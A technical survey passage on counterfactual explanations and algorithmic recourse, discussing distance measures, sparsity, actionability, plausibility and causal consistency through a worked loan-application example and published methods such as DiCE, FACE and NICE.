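In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object to any scaling that relies only on the training data. One lender's data might make $5,000 of extra income equivalent to another year in the same job, while a competitor's data might make it $10,000. The lenders could then give the same person different explanations, with nothing outside the data to show which is right. In the loan example, if the MAD of debt were 6 instead of 4 but the applicant and the bank's rule stayed the same, B's L1 distance would fall from 1.25 to 0.83 and B would replace A as the closest candidate.

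More fundamentally, spread measures how much people differ from one another, not how hard it is for one person to change. Incomes vary widely because people have different jobs and training, but that doesn't mean any one of them can easily earn more. Age also varies widely, and nobody can choose a different one. Barocas and colleagues argue that, for advice, distance should reflect how much money, effort or time a change would really take. This differs from person to person and can depend on timing. Waiting six months to qualify may be easier than working for a raise, unless the applicant needs the loan now.

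This objection is strong against using these distances for advice, but weaker against using them to contest a decision, where effort doesn't matter. Wachter and colleagues point out that the L1 distance fits a simple model of mistakes in a person's file. If errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with the size of the error, then the smallest L1 change that reverses the decision is also the most likely set of errors to have caused it. For this purpose, it would be better to scale each feature by the spread of its errors than by the spread of its values.

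A distance based on effort would also be a poor choice for revealing discrimination. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations favouring easy changes may hide how much a decision depended on race or another fixed characteristic, and may leave people thinking the result was within their control.

### Personal weights and what they cost

The usual reply is to give each feature a weight for its difficulty:

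d(x, c) = Σj wj |xj − cj| / MADj

Suppose one applicant can easily take extra shifts but has no savings, and so gives income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of 3. A then has a distance of 1.00 and B has 3.75, so A is closer. Another applicant has savings but a fixed salary, and reverses the weights. A's distance is now 3.00 and B's is 1.25, so B is closer. The bank would have the same data on both applicants, but each would get the suggestion that is more useful to them.

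The researcher often has to supply the weights. *Follow the Herd* (2026) uses a handwritten cost function for graduate admissions, which adds 100 if an applicant's previous grades, university tier or gender changes, and gives a weight of 10 to increases in exam score and in the quality of the personal statement. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses an L2 distance with a weight for each feature, and makes the weight prohibitively large for features that can't change. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) instead estimates how difficult each feature is to change. Its estimates came close to the true values in an experiment where those were known, but they can't be checked this way for real applicants, whose true values are unknown.

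Mothilal and colleagues think users should ideally enter their own preferences, but De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* that people can rarely express these as numbers. People can more easily say which of two options they would rather carry out, and a program can infer weights from their answers. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024) do this in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one option to another depends on how the options' costs compare. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) learns a matrix of weights for one person, so the cost of changing two features together can differ from what their separate weights would suggest.

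Tests of such methods are encouraging. De Toni and colleagues report suggestions that require up to 50% less effort from the user, and in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators preferred options fitted to stated preferences by 57% to 25%.

Personal weights can make other properties worse. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested them on partly simulated loan data, with randomly generated rankings of which features were hardest to change. Without personal weights, the paper's neural method recommended that 85% of people change the feature they found hardest. With weights that rose steadily with difficulty, this fell to 3%. But the share of counterfactuals at least as typical of the data as the original case also fell, from 89% to 53%. A slower search that required every counterfactual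 to meet this standard still recommended changing the hardest feature to 44% of people, down from 61% without weights.

To judge which changes are easy for an applicant, a lender might also need private information about their health, family and plans for further study. Barocas and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox", because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to give them more control. They acknowledge that people willingly tell a lawyer private things in return for tailored advice. But a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, while a lender generally has no such duty and, if it sets the weights, could choose them to increase its own profits. Asking applicants only to rank a few features would reveal less about them, but would also miss much of what makes a change hard.

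Learning weights from choices also creates a risk for the lender. Each option it shows is another input that the model would approve, and Barocas and colleagues warn that enough of them could let someone reconstruct the model. In the loan example, an applicant who sees A and B can work out the bank's entire rule if they know that the boundary is a straight line and that both points lie on it.

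## Sparsity: how many features change?

Candidate A changes one number in the loan application and C changes two, so A is sparser even though C is closer by L2 distance. The usual measure of sparsity is the L0 distance, the number of changed features:

L0(x, c) = Σj 1(xj ≠ cj)

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. *FCx* (2026), a recent method for generating counterfactuals, uses this count. Mothilal and colleagues instead report the share of features left unchanged, averaged over a set of k counterfactuals for a model with d features:

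sparsity = 1 − (1/kd) Σi L0(x, ci)

A higher score is better here. A scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, C scores 0, and the set of A, B and C scores 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. If the bank recorded 20 features instead of two, A would score 0.95 and C 0.90, although the applicant would get the same advice. The plain count is therefore safer for comparing results across datasets.

Neither measure depends on the size of a change. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) point out in *NICE* that advice to get a $200 raise is no sparser than advice to get a $10,000 one. Even raising an income from 40 to 40.01 counts as a change.

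Keane and Smyth looked for sparse counterfactuals among real cases in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020). They paired cases from opposite sides of the decision boundary in several public datasets and counted the features that differed. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of pairs differed in only one or two features, and most differed in more than five. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal produced more sparse pairs, but they usually remained very rare. These figures cover every pair, including pairs of very dissimilar people, so a particular applicant may still have a sparse match in the data. But a method that offers only real cases will often have to offer one that changes many features.

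### Smallest sets and irreducible sets

Even when a counterfactual needs every change it makes, another may change fewer features. If the applicant makes only the income change in C and leaves debt at 15, the score is 16.1. If they make only the debt change and leave income at 40, it is 13.9. The bank refuses the loan in both cases, so C needs both changes. But raising income by 10 instead of 6.1 would be enough without changing debt.

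Under Amgoud and Cooper's stricter test, a set of changed features is irreducible if no smaller selection from those features could change the decision, whatever values they took. C fails this test and A passes it.

Every smallest set is irreducible, but an irreducible set may not be the smallest. Suppose the bank adds 5 points for having a savings account, 5 for repaying by direct debit and 10 for having a guarantor, and the applicant has none of these. Opening the account and setting up the direct debit would together supply the missing 10 points, and neither would be enough alone, so the pair is irreducible. But finding a guarantor would need only one change. Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking whether a set is the smallest is co-NP-complete when the features are yes/no and the model is a logical formula, so no known method is fast in every case.

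### Reasons for wanting few changes

The most common argument for sparsity is about memory. Brughmans and colleagues trace it to psychological research suggesting that people can process only five to nine pieces of information at once. That limit is a good reason not to give someone a list of 14 changes, but it doesn't justify preferring one change to three.

Wachter and colleagues argue that a few changes are easier to communicate and understand than many. In *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) likewise assume that users find explanations with fewer features simpler. Mothilal and colleagues add that a counterfactual is more feasible if it changes fewer features, though this depends heavily on which features they are, since even a single change, such as getting a degree, can be hard to make.

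Studies of users are compatible with a limit of a few changed features, but they don't support treating one change as better than two or three. Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm varied the number of changes in a series of studies in 2020, and found that people liked explanations with two or three much better than those with one. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings from 206 people and found that an explanation's complexity appeared to be independent of how satisfying they found it. When people write counterfactuals themselves, they don't seem to aim for the smallest change. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) cites research in which they tended to describe a typical member of the other class, which in the loan example would be D.

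### When the closest counterfactual is also sparse

Whether the closest counterfactual is sparse depends on the distance. With a linear score the reason is easy to work out. Suppose the applicant is G points short of approval. Let uj be the change in feature j, measured in MADs, and let aj be the number of points that one such unit adds to the score. The bank approves the loan if

Σj aj uj ≥ G

In the loan example G is 10, and the effects are 10 for income and −8 for debt, since more debt lowers the score.

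Let M be the largest effect, ignoring signs. No feature can supply more than M points per unit of change, so

G ≤ Σj aj uj ≤ M Σj |uj|

The last sum is the L1 distance, so the distance is at least G/M. The applicant reaches this minimum by changing only the most effective feature, because changing any other gains fewer points per unit of distance. Here the minimum is 10/10 = 1, which candidate A achieves. Candidate B changes only debt and has a distance of 10/8 = 1.25.

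For L2, a standard result called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

G ≤ Σj aj uj ≤ √(Σj aj²) · √(Σj uj²)

The last factor is the L2 distance, so it must be at least G/√(Σj aj²). It reaches this minimum only when the changes are proportional to the effects:

uj = G aj / Σi ai²

Under L2, the closest counterfactual changes every feature that affects the score. In the loan example, the squared effects add up to 164, so income rises by 10 × 10/164 = 0.61 MADs and debt falls by 10 × 8/164 = 0.49 MADs. This is candidate C, at a distance of 10/√164 = 0.78.

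The difference grows with more features. If each of 20 features added 10 points per MAD, the closest counterfactual by L2 would change all 20 by 0.05 MADs, at a distance of 0.22, whereas changing one feature by a full MAD would give a distance of 1. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* notes that in credit decisions, too, the shortest route across the boundary may involve many changes to someone's finances and lifestyle. In the 20-feature example, both options have an L1 distance of 1, so L1 favours the sparse one only when some features add more points per MAD than others.

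Ustun and colleagues show that, with a linear score, changing one feature is always enough if that feature affects the score and can move without limit. Real features have limits, though. Suppose the applicant cannot earn more than 45. Raising income to 45 is a change of 0.5 MADs and adds 5 points to the score. The other 5 points must come from cutting debt by 2.5, or 0.625 MADs. The resulting counterfactual, with an income of 45 and a debt of 12.5, has an L1 distance of 1.125, compared with 1.25 for B, which changes only debt. Even minimizing L1 distance now changes two features, while minimizing L0 still selects B. If the applicant also couldn't reduce debt below 12, B would be infeasible and every valid counterfactual would change both features.

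A curved boundary can have a similar effect. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate diabetes risk from eight features, and used the L1 distance to find changes that would give each person a risk score of 0.5. The changes involved only insulin level for two of the three people they describe, and both insulin and blood glucose for the third.

Sparsity is one kind of proximity, measured by the L0 distance, which counts the features changed. Minimizing the L1 distance often leads to the same counterfactual, but it can produce two moderate changes instead of one large one. When Brughmans and colleagues ranked ten methods on 40 datasets, the rankings for sparsity had correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with those for L1 distance and 0.76 to 0.82 with those for L2. This fits the linear case, but the correlations are probably too high, because a method that found no counterfactual got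 the worst rank on every measure, and five of the ten methods failed in more than a fifth of cases.

### Why a search cannot just count the changes

Many searches use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the features in the direction that most reduces a formula's value. The L0 distance provides no such direction. As income falls from 50 towards 40, the count stays at 1, then drops to 0 at exactly 40. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at 40, where it is undefined.

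Mothilal and colleagues leave sparsity out of their formula because it is non-convex, meaning that a point between two others can score worse than the average of their scores. For example, A and B each change one feature, but the point halfway between them, with an income of 45 and a debt of 12.5, changes two. But their formula is already non-convex when the model is a neural network, and they still use gradient descent on it. The more serious obstacle is that the number of changed features has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

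### An L1 penalty

The simplest remedy is to penalise L1 distance instead of squared L2 distance. The slope of the L1 penalty doesn't shrink as a change gets smaller, so the first dollar of a change adds as much to the penalty as the last. The slope of the squared L2 penalty falls to zero at the original value, so very small changes add almost nothing.

In the loan example, the search with an L1 penalty settles where one more MAD of income would add 1 to both the benefit and the penalty. Income adds 10 points per MAD, so each point is then worth 0.1. Cutting debt by one MAD would add 8 points, worth 0.8, but would also add 1 to the penalty, so debt stays at 15.

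In practice, gradient descent moves in steps and can keep jumping back and forth across the original value without landing on it. It might return a debt of 14.99, which still counts as a change. A solver for linear programmes, problems in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, avoids this. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* shows that the search is a linear programme when the model is linear and the distance is a weighted L1. To handle the absolute values in this distance, *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) adds a helper variable for each change, requires it to be at least as large as the change in either direction, and minimises the sum of the helpers.

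### Restoring original values

Another remedy is to find a valid counterfactual first and then undo as many changes as possible. Laugel and colleagues do this in a method called Growing Spheres. It samples points at increasing distances from the original case until the model gives one of them a different decision. It then does the following:

1. Find the feature with the smallest remaining change and restore its original value.
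2. Ask the model for its decision on the result.
3. If the decision is still the desired one, repeat. If not, return the last version that worked.

D has an income of 60 and a debt of 8. Its change in debt is smaller than its change in income, measured in MADs, so the procedure restores debt first. With debt back at 15, the score is 30 and the bank still approves. Restoring income as well lowers the score to 10, which is too low for approval, so the procedure stops and returns an income of 60 and a debt of 15. This counterfactual changes only one feature, but it requires twice the raise in A and no longer resembles the approved applicants, who owe around 8.

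When the procedure starts from C, it returns C unchanged, because restoring debt lowers the score to 16.1. It cannot reach A because it only restores old values and never increases another change to compensate. Restoration works best when the first search goes well past the boundary.

The order in which changes are removed also matters. Suppose a search has given the applicant the savings account, the direct debit and the guarantor, for a score of 30. Removing the guarantor first leaves a score of 20, and neither of the other two changes can then be removed. Removing the account and then the direct debit also leaves 20, but with only the guarantor remaining. Laugel and colleagues' version can stop before it reaches an irreducible set, because a small change with a large effect may end the process while larger, useless changes remain.

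Mothilal and colleagues' version restores only numerical features that changed by less than a threshold. The threshold is either the MAD or the 10th percentile of the feature's non-zero distances from its median, whichever is smaller, because they found that the MAD alone could be too large. D would stay as it is because both of its changes are larger than one MAD. In their experiments, restoration increased sparsity on all four datasets and brought the numerical features closer to their original values, but it also made the counterfactuals in each set more alike. Restoration can do little for a dataset such as German credit, where most features are categorical. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes a similar technique for images, which resets regions of the altered image to their original pixels.

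The results of restoration vary. In an example from Laugel and colleagues, Growing Spheres changed two of a news article's 58 features to explain why a model expected it to be unpopular. In *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024), however, a public software package's version of Growing Spheres changed an average of 14 features on census income data, while DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues' method, changed 2.2. Either the package's version leaves out the restoration step or the step did very little.

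Brughmans and colleagues work in the opposite direction. Their method, NICE, finds the nearest real case that the model correctly assigns to the other class, then copies its values into the original case one feature at a time. At each step, the version designed for sparsity copies the value that moves the model's score furthest towards the desired decision, and it stops as soon as the decision changes. If no earlier step changes the decision, it ends with an exact copy of the real case, so it always finds a counterfactual. The sparsity version had the best average rank for sparsity of the ten methods they compared.

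### Integer programming

An integer programme can count changes directly, because it allows variables that must be whole numbers. Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, give each feature a switch sj that must be 0 or 1. With every numerical feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the constraints are

sj ≥ |cj − xj| for every feature j

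Σj sj ≤ S

Any change to a feature, however small, forces its switch to 1, and S is the largest number of features that can change. For a categorical feature, choosing a new category turns on the switch. The solver then finds the closest valid counterfactual within this limit.

For the applicant who cannot earn more than 45, S = 2 gives an income of 45 and a debt of 12.5, at an L1 distance of 1.125, while S = 1 gives B, at a distance of 1.25. Limiting the explanation to one change adds 0.125 to the distance, and the bank can decide whether the shorter explanation is worth the extra distance.

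Němeček and colleagues didn't use the limit in their experiments, where minimising L1 distance with an integer programme already gave sparse results. The table compares the average number of features changed by this method, by DiCE and by the version of *FACE* that links each case to its nearest neighbours.

| Dataset | Features | Integer programme with L1 | DiCE | *FACE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
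| Census income | 9 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| German credit | 20 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 7.1 |

The comparison is rough because the methods did not all succeed on the same cases. *FACE* can return only real cases, which rarely differ from the original in just a few features. For the other two methods, the researchers generated up to ten counterfactuals and kept the one most typical of the data. DiCE is designed to make its counterfactuals differ from one another. This may be partly why it changed 4.5 features on the census data here but only 2.2 in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, though that paper also used a different model.

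An integer programme that runs to completion finds the best possible solution under the chosen constraints. Neither an L1 penalty with gradient descent nor greedy restoration guarantees this. But the solver needs the model written as linear constraints, which is possible for linear models, decision trees and many neural networks but requires access to the model's internals. The search can also be slow, because the number of feature combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Němeček and colleagues stopped each search after two minutes and used the best solutions found by then.

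## Feasibility: could the suggested change happen?

A counterfactual that changes only one feature by a small amount can still describe something that will never happen. Feasibility has three parts: actionability, plausibility and causal consistency. A counterfactual can satisfy any two of them and fail the third.

### What the applicant can change

Candidate D is plausible. It is also causally consistent, since someone whose income rose by 20 could well pay off 7 of debt. But it isn't actionable for an applicant on a fixed salary. A and C also raise income, so B is the only candidate this applicant could use.

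Ustun and colleagues build such limits into the search:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = y′ and a ∈ A(x)

Here, a is the list of changes to each feature, and A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. For an immutable feature, the only permitted change is zero. Some other features can change in only one direction. For example, people can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and their age can only rise. A(x) also excludes changes that make no sense, such as going from five credit cards to half a card.

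Some limits come from the applicant. Mothilal and colleagues let users set a range for each feature, such as an income of no more than $200,000, or list the features that may change. Other limits depend on a second feature. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give the example of someone who cannot apply for credit while on a temporary visa.

Feasibility also depends on how long a change takes. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, point out that age rises at a fixed rate, which most methods ignore even when they correctly allow age only to increase. A counterfactual that adds six years to someone's age is technically actionable, but the person would have to wait six years to meet it.

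The data can't show which features a person can change, so someone has to decide, and the decision is often a matter of judgement. For example, people can change their marital status, but Ustun and colleagues list it among the features that a lender should not treat as actionable.

### When no valid counterfactual exists

If the score is linear and each feature has its own range, it is easy to check whether any permitted change would work. We set each changeable feature to the most favourable value the person could reach, leave the immutable features alone, and compute the score. If the applicant's income is fixed at 40 and they can't cut their debt below 12, the best possible score is 40 − 2 × 12 = 16. The bank requires 20, so no valid counterfactual exists.

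An immutable feature can put approval out of reach for some people and not for others. Suppose the bank subtracts 10 points from anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan, and two applicants can each reach, at best, an income of 45 and a debt of 10, worth 25 points. The one with a clean record would get the loan, but the one who defaulted would score 15 and could never get it. Ustun and colleagues show that this can happen with any linear model that uses an immutable feature if all its features have limits. It can't happen if people can freely change every feature the model uses, provided the model doesn't give everyone the same decision.

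Whole-number features and rules that link features make the check harder, so Ustun and colleagues use an integer programme. In their experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second to return either the easiest permitted change or a proof that there was none. Most other methods can't provide such a proof. A gradient search may stop before it reaches a valid counterfactual, and a search among real cases can miss one that matches nobody in the data. For non-linear models, Ustun and colleagues suggest using a linear approximation around the applicant. This may find a change that works, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

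Ustun and colleagues also showed how easily a lender could accidentally leave people with no way to reverse a refusal. They trained several credit models on data about 30,000 people, varying a penalty that makes a model rely on fewer features. The penalty had little effect on accuracy. With a small penalty, everyone the model refused could reverse the decision, but as the penalty grew, the model dropped features that people could change, and fewer people could reverse it. For those who still could, the median change required in at least one feature rose from 20 to 39 percentiles. The researchers traced the lack of options to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that a default stops counting after enough time.

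A claim that no counterfactual exists depends on the limits set on how far features may change. If the limits are too tight, the bank may tell people that they have no options when they do. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose limits, even though these permit absurd advice, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. An auditor can spot such advice by the size of the change it requires.

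### Whether the counterfactual resembles real cases

Suppose the applicant has enough savings to pay off 5 of debt. Candidate B is then actionable, and it is causally consistent if paying off debt doesn't affect income. But if hardly anyone who earns 40 owes as little as 10, B isn't plausible.

*FACE* gives two reasons for caution about B, even though the applicant can reach it. A case without precedent may be harder to reach than it looks. Models also tend to be less reliable where data are scarce, so someone who gets the loan this way may be more likely to default than the model predicts. The first reason matters little when the applicant has the money in the bank, but the second still applies. Neither matters much to someone contesting an error in their file, because their true circumstances may be unusual.

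Researchers measure plausibility in several ways. The simplest is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real cases:

Σi wi d(c, x[i])

Here x[1] to x[k] are the k nearest cases and the weights wi add up to 1. Suppose one past applicant earned 41 and owed 10, and everyone else was at least one MAD away from B. Many applicants are about 0.2 away from D. If k is 1, B scores 0.1 and D scores 0.2, so B looks more plausible only because of one unusual applicant. With five neighbours and equal weights, D still scores 0.2 but B scores at least (0.1 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.82. In *CountARFactuals*, Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) note this weakness in an earlier method that used one neighbour by default.

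A case can also lie close to real ones and still break a rule that they all obey. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) describes an estate agency that always contacts a customer in the same way throughout a negotiation. In one of the paper's example counterfactuals, the agency phones the customer first and emails later. This sequence differs from one that the rules allow in only one of eight steps, so the distance between them is 1/8.

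Plain distance also penalises cases from groups that are naturally spread out. Suppose the bank has a few very high earners whose incomes are typically 20 apart. A counterfactual in the middle of this group would be about 2 MADs from its neighbours, so it would look less plausible than B, although it is a typical member of the group. The Local Outlier Factor corrects for this by comparing densities:

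LOF(c) = average of (density around a neighbour ÷ density around c)

The average is over the k nearest cases, and the density around a point is roughly one divided by its average distance to its own neighbours. The counterfactual among the high earners scores about 1, while B scores well above 1 because most of its neighbours belong to much denser groups. But a few faulty records could also score about 1 if they were evenly spread. Němeček and colleagues object that the result depends on the size of the dataset. The measure is also awkward to put in an integer programme because the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of cases.

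### Estimating how likely a case is

Another approach is to fit a model of the whole population and use it to estimate how probable the counterfactual is. Němeček and colleagues use a sum-product network, which multiplies simple distributions for single features within each group of similar cases, then takes a weighted sum over the groups.

For the loan, suppose 60% of applicants belong to a lower-earning group. Half of this group earn about 40, a tenth earn about 60, and a tenth owe between 7 and 11. In the higher-earning group, which makes up the other 40%, 5% earn about 40, half earn about 60, and 60% owe between 7 and 11. The probability of a case like B is then

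0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.042

The table compares this with the result of ignoring the groups and multiplying the overall share of applicants with each income by the overall share with each debt.

| Candidate | Income | Debt | Ignoring groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 10 | 0.096 | 0.042 |
| D | 60 | 8 | 0.078 | 0.126 |

D is three times as likely as B in the calculation with groups, because B's income and debt rarely occur together. B looks more likely than D when the features are treated separately, since each of its values is common on its own.

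Němeček and colleagues wanted to avoid the drawbacks of other density models. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every real case and adds them up, handles categories badly. Gaussian mixtures, which describe the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, can't handle them at all. Variational autoencoders, a type of neural network, give only a lower bound on the likelihood. But the sum-product network's sums don't fit into an integer programme after the switch to logarithms, so Němeček and colleagues replace each sum with its largest term. For B this gives 0.03 instead of 0.042, and with two groups the result is never less than half the true value.

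Dandl and colleagues use an adversarial random forest, which is built from many decision trees. The procedure generates artificial cases, trains the forest to tell them from real ones, uses the forest to generate better artificial cases, and repeats this until the forest can no longer tell the difference. By then the features are roughly independent within each leaf, the region at the end of a tree's branch. The estimated density is

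p(c) = Σl πl Πj plj(cj)

where πl is the weight of leaf l and plj is the distribution of feature j within it. This is again a weighted sum of products, with leaves in place of groups.

The test of the measure used data generated from known distributions, so the true likelihood of each counterfactual could be calculated. The median correlation with that likelihood was 0.84 for the forest and 0.69 for the distance to the nearest case. This is good evidence against relying on one neighbour, but it doesn't show how well a measure using more neighbours would have done.

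A case with low likelihood may be impossible or just unusual. Someone with a rare disability may have a low likelihood before and after any change, even if the change is achievable. For numerical features, ranking counterfactuals by likelihood can also depend on how the data are recorded, since replacing income with its logarithm changes the densities. Densities also become harder to compare when there are many features.

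Brughmans and colleagues instead use an autoencoder in one version of NICE. This is a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then rebuilds the case from them. It learns to rebuild cases like those in the data accurately, so a large error suggests that a case is unusual. But a small error doesn't guarantee that similar cases exist. Suppose a simple autoencoder reduces each applicant to a position along the straight line through the original case and D. It would perfectly rebuild an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 1, because that point is on the line, even if nobody in the data earns more than 70.

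None of these measures shows that a change is possible for a particular person. Dandl and colleagues, for example, explain why a model rated a Taiwanese coffee as bad. One of their counterfactuals changes the country to Colombia and the variety from Typica to Caturra, the most common variety among the Colombian coffees in the data. The combination is plausible, but a farmer in Taiwan can't move the farm to Colombia. They say that plausible counterfactuals are not generally recommendations for action. They also ask whether a counterfactual should always stay close to the data, since changing the decision may require going beyond it.

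### Whether the route is realistic

A counterfactual may be plausible but have no realistic route to it. *FACE* gives the example of a lender telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary. Many people earn that much, but the applicant would probably need to gain skills first. The paper's method therefore requires the whole path to the counterfactual to run through well-populated regions of the data, and selects a distant case with such a path over a closer one without it.

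*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) gives the cost of a path γ as

∫ −log p(γ(t)) ‖γ′(t)‖ dt

This multiplies the length of each tiny stretch by a penalty that grows as the density p falls. *FACE* approximates the cost with a network of real cases:

1. Link every pair of cases that are no more than a distance ε apart.
2. Remove links that the person can't or won't follow, such as those that change their sex or require a divorce.
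3. Give each remaining link a cost, which is its length times −log of the density at its midpoint.
4. Keep as possible targets the cases that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions.
5. Find the cheapest path from the original case to any target.

In the loan example, the straight line from the applicant to D is 2.66 MADs long. If the density at its midpoint is 0.01, its weighted length is 2.66 × 4.61 = 12.3. A detour through three other applicants might have four steps of 0.8 MADs each, with a density of 0.2 at every midpoint. The detour is longer, at 3.2 MADs, but its weighted length is only 3.2 × 1.61 = 5.2. A maximum step of 1 MAD would rule out the straight line.

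The results depend heavily on the maximum step. In one test on artificial data, *FACE* linked each case to a few of its nearest neighbours. With two neighbours and a maximum step of 0.25, it found no counterfactual. With four neighbours and a step of 0.35, it found a good one, and with ten neighbours and a step of 0.80, it found a bad one. A failed search may therefore mean only that the settings are too strict. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) also raises a problem of fairness.

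Small steps follow the populated regions more accurately, but they exclude people who have few others near them, such as members of under-represented groups. To include these people, the paper's method allows longer steps and checks the density at several points along each one. The density must be high enough either at every point or on average.

Even a well-populated path links different people observed at one moment, so it doesn't show that anyone has moved from one stage to the next. Some steps also rule out others. Sokol and colleagues call this "loss of opportunity" and give the example of a patient whose first treatment prevents a second because the drugs are incompatible. Similarly, a loan applicant who spends their savings on reducing debt can't spend them on a course that might have raised their income.

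### Changes that cause other changes

Many 30-year-olds have a doctorate, and a 30-year-old without one can study for it. A counterfactual that adds a doctorate and leaves the age at 30 is therefore plausible, and each of its values looks actionable. But it isn't causally consistent, because the person would be older by the time they earned the degree.

Mothilal and colleagues tested how often counterfactuals for a model that predicts income suggest infeasible changes to education. They applied two rules: a person's level of education cannot fall, and it cannot rise unless their age does too. Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed education, and more than a third of those broke a rule, mostly by adding a degree without increasing age. Among people who already had advanced degrees, almost half of the changes to education were infeasible, often because they lowered the level.

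Mothilal and colleagues filtered out the counterfactuals that broke the rules. This is simple and requires no full causal model, but it catches only the problems that someone has thought of. One of their examples is a 22-year-old woman with a high-school education. The filter would reject a counterfactual that gives her a professional degree at 22, but it would accept one that makes her a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. Filtering can also leave too few options, and Mothilal and colleagues say that applying the rules during the search would be more efficient. Buliga and colleagues do this for rules about the order of events, by allowing only changes that follow those rules.

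Karimi and colleagues go further and search for actions instead of altered cases. They treat an action as an intervention, which sets a feature to a new value and then lets the effects spread to other features. The task becomes

minimise cost(action) subject to f(c) = y′

where c is the case that results from the action and all its effects.

Suppose that for every extra 1 of income, the loan applicant would pay off 0.25 of debt. Their debt then follows the equation

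debt = u − 0.25 × income

where u stands for everything else that affects this person's debt. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out u from the present values: 15 + 0.25 × 40 = 25.
2. Set income to its new value, say 46.67.
3. Recalculate debt: 25 − 0.25 × 46.67 = 13.33.

The new score is 46.67 − 2 × 13.33 = 20, so the bank approves the loan. The applicant needs a raise of 6.67, compared with 10 for candidate A, because each extra 1 of income adds 1 point directly and another 0.5 by reducing debt. But the resulting case has an L1 distance of 1.08 from the original, while A's is 1.00. A search for the closest counterfactual would therefore return A, which requires a larger raise than necessary.

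Karimi and colleagues' own example works the same way. A bank refuses a loan to someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. If their savings stayed the same, they would need a $25,000 raise to get the loan. If they save 30% of any raise, a $10,000 raise is enough.

Effects can also work against the applicant. A better-paid job might require a move to an expensive city and more borrowing. The table shows how the necessary raise depends on the change in debt.

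| Change in debt per extra 1 of income | Raise needed | Resulting debt |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 6.67 | 13.33 |
| −0.10 | 8.33 | 14.17 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 15.00 |
| +0.25 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

Candidate A is the third row, where income has no effect on debt. In the last row, an applicant who followed A and earned 10 more would owe 17.5 and score only 15, so the bank would refuse them again. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with length of employment, which resets to zero when someone changes jobs to raise their income, so they may still not qualify. If they wait for a raise instead, they also gain time in the job, so they may qualify with a smaller increase than the explanation asked for.

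The result also depends on whether an action replaces the usual causes of a feature or adds to them. Suppose the applicant earns 4 more, which reduces debt by 1, and also makes a one-off payment of 2. Debt falls to 12 and the score is exactly 20. If the calculation instead fixes debt at 13, as though the one-off payment had replaced the regular ones, the score is 18. Karimi and colleagues say the right choice depends on the feature, and someone has to make it before the search begins.

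Causal knowledge also changes what counts as actionable. People can't set their own credit scores, but their scores may rise when they save more. A search that holds every non-actionable feature fixed would miss this, so Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that can't change at all, such as race, from those that change only as a result of something else.

The researchers tested their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the ordinary recommendations took an average of 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for another. These results depend on the causal model, which the researchers built by choosing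 which features affect which and fitting linear equations to the data. If the equations are wrong, the lower-effort recommendations may not work.

### Doing without a causal model

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. Besides arguing that errors in a file can be independent of one another, they point out that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. Their diabetes model used features such as number of pregnancies, age and body mass index. Requiring a company to work out and explain to the public how these affect one another would be extremely demanding and might be irrelevant to the person's question. They accept that causal models could help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, but they wanted to show how much is possible with minimal assumptions.

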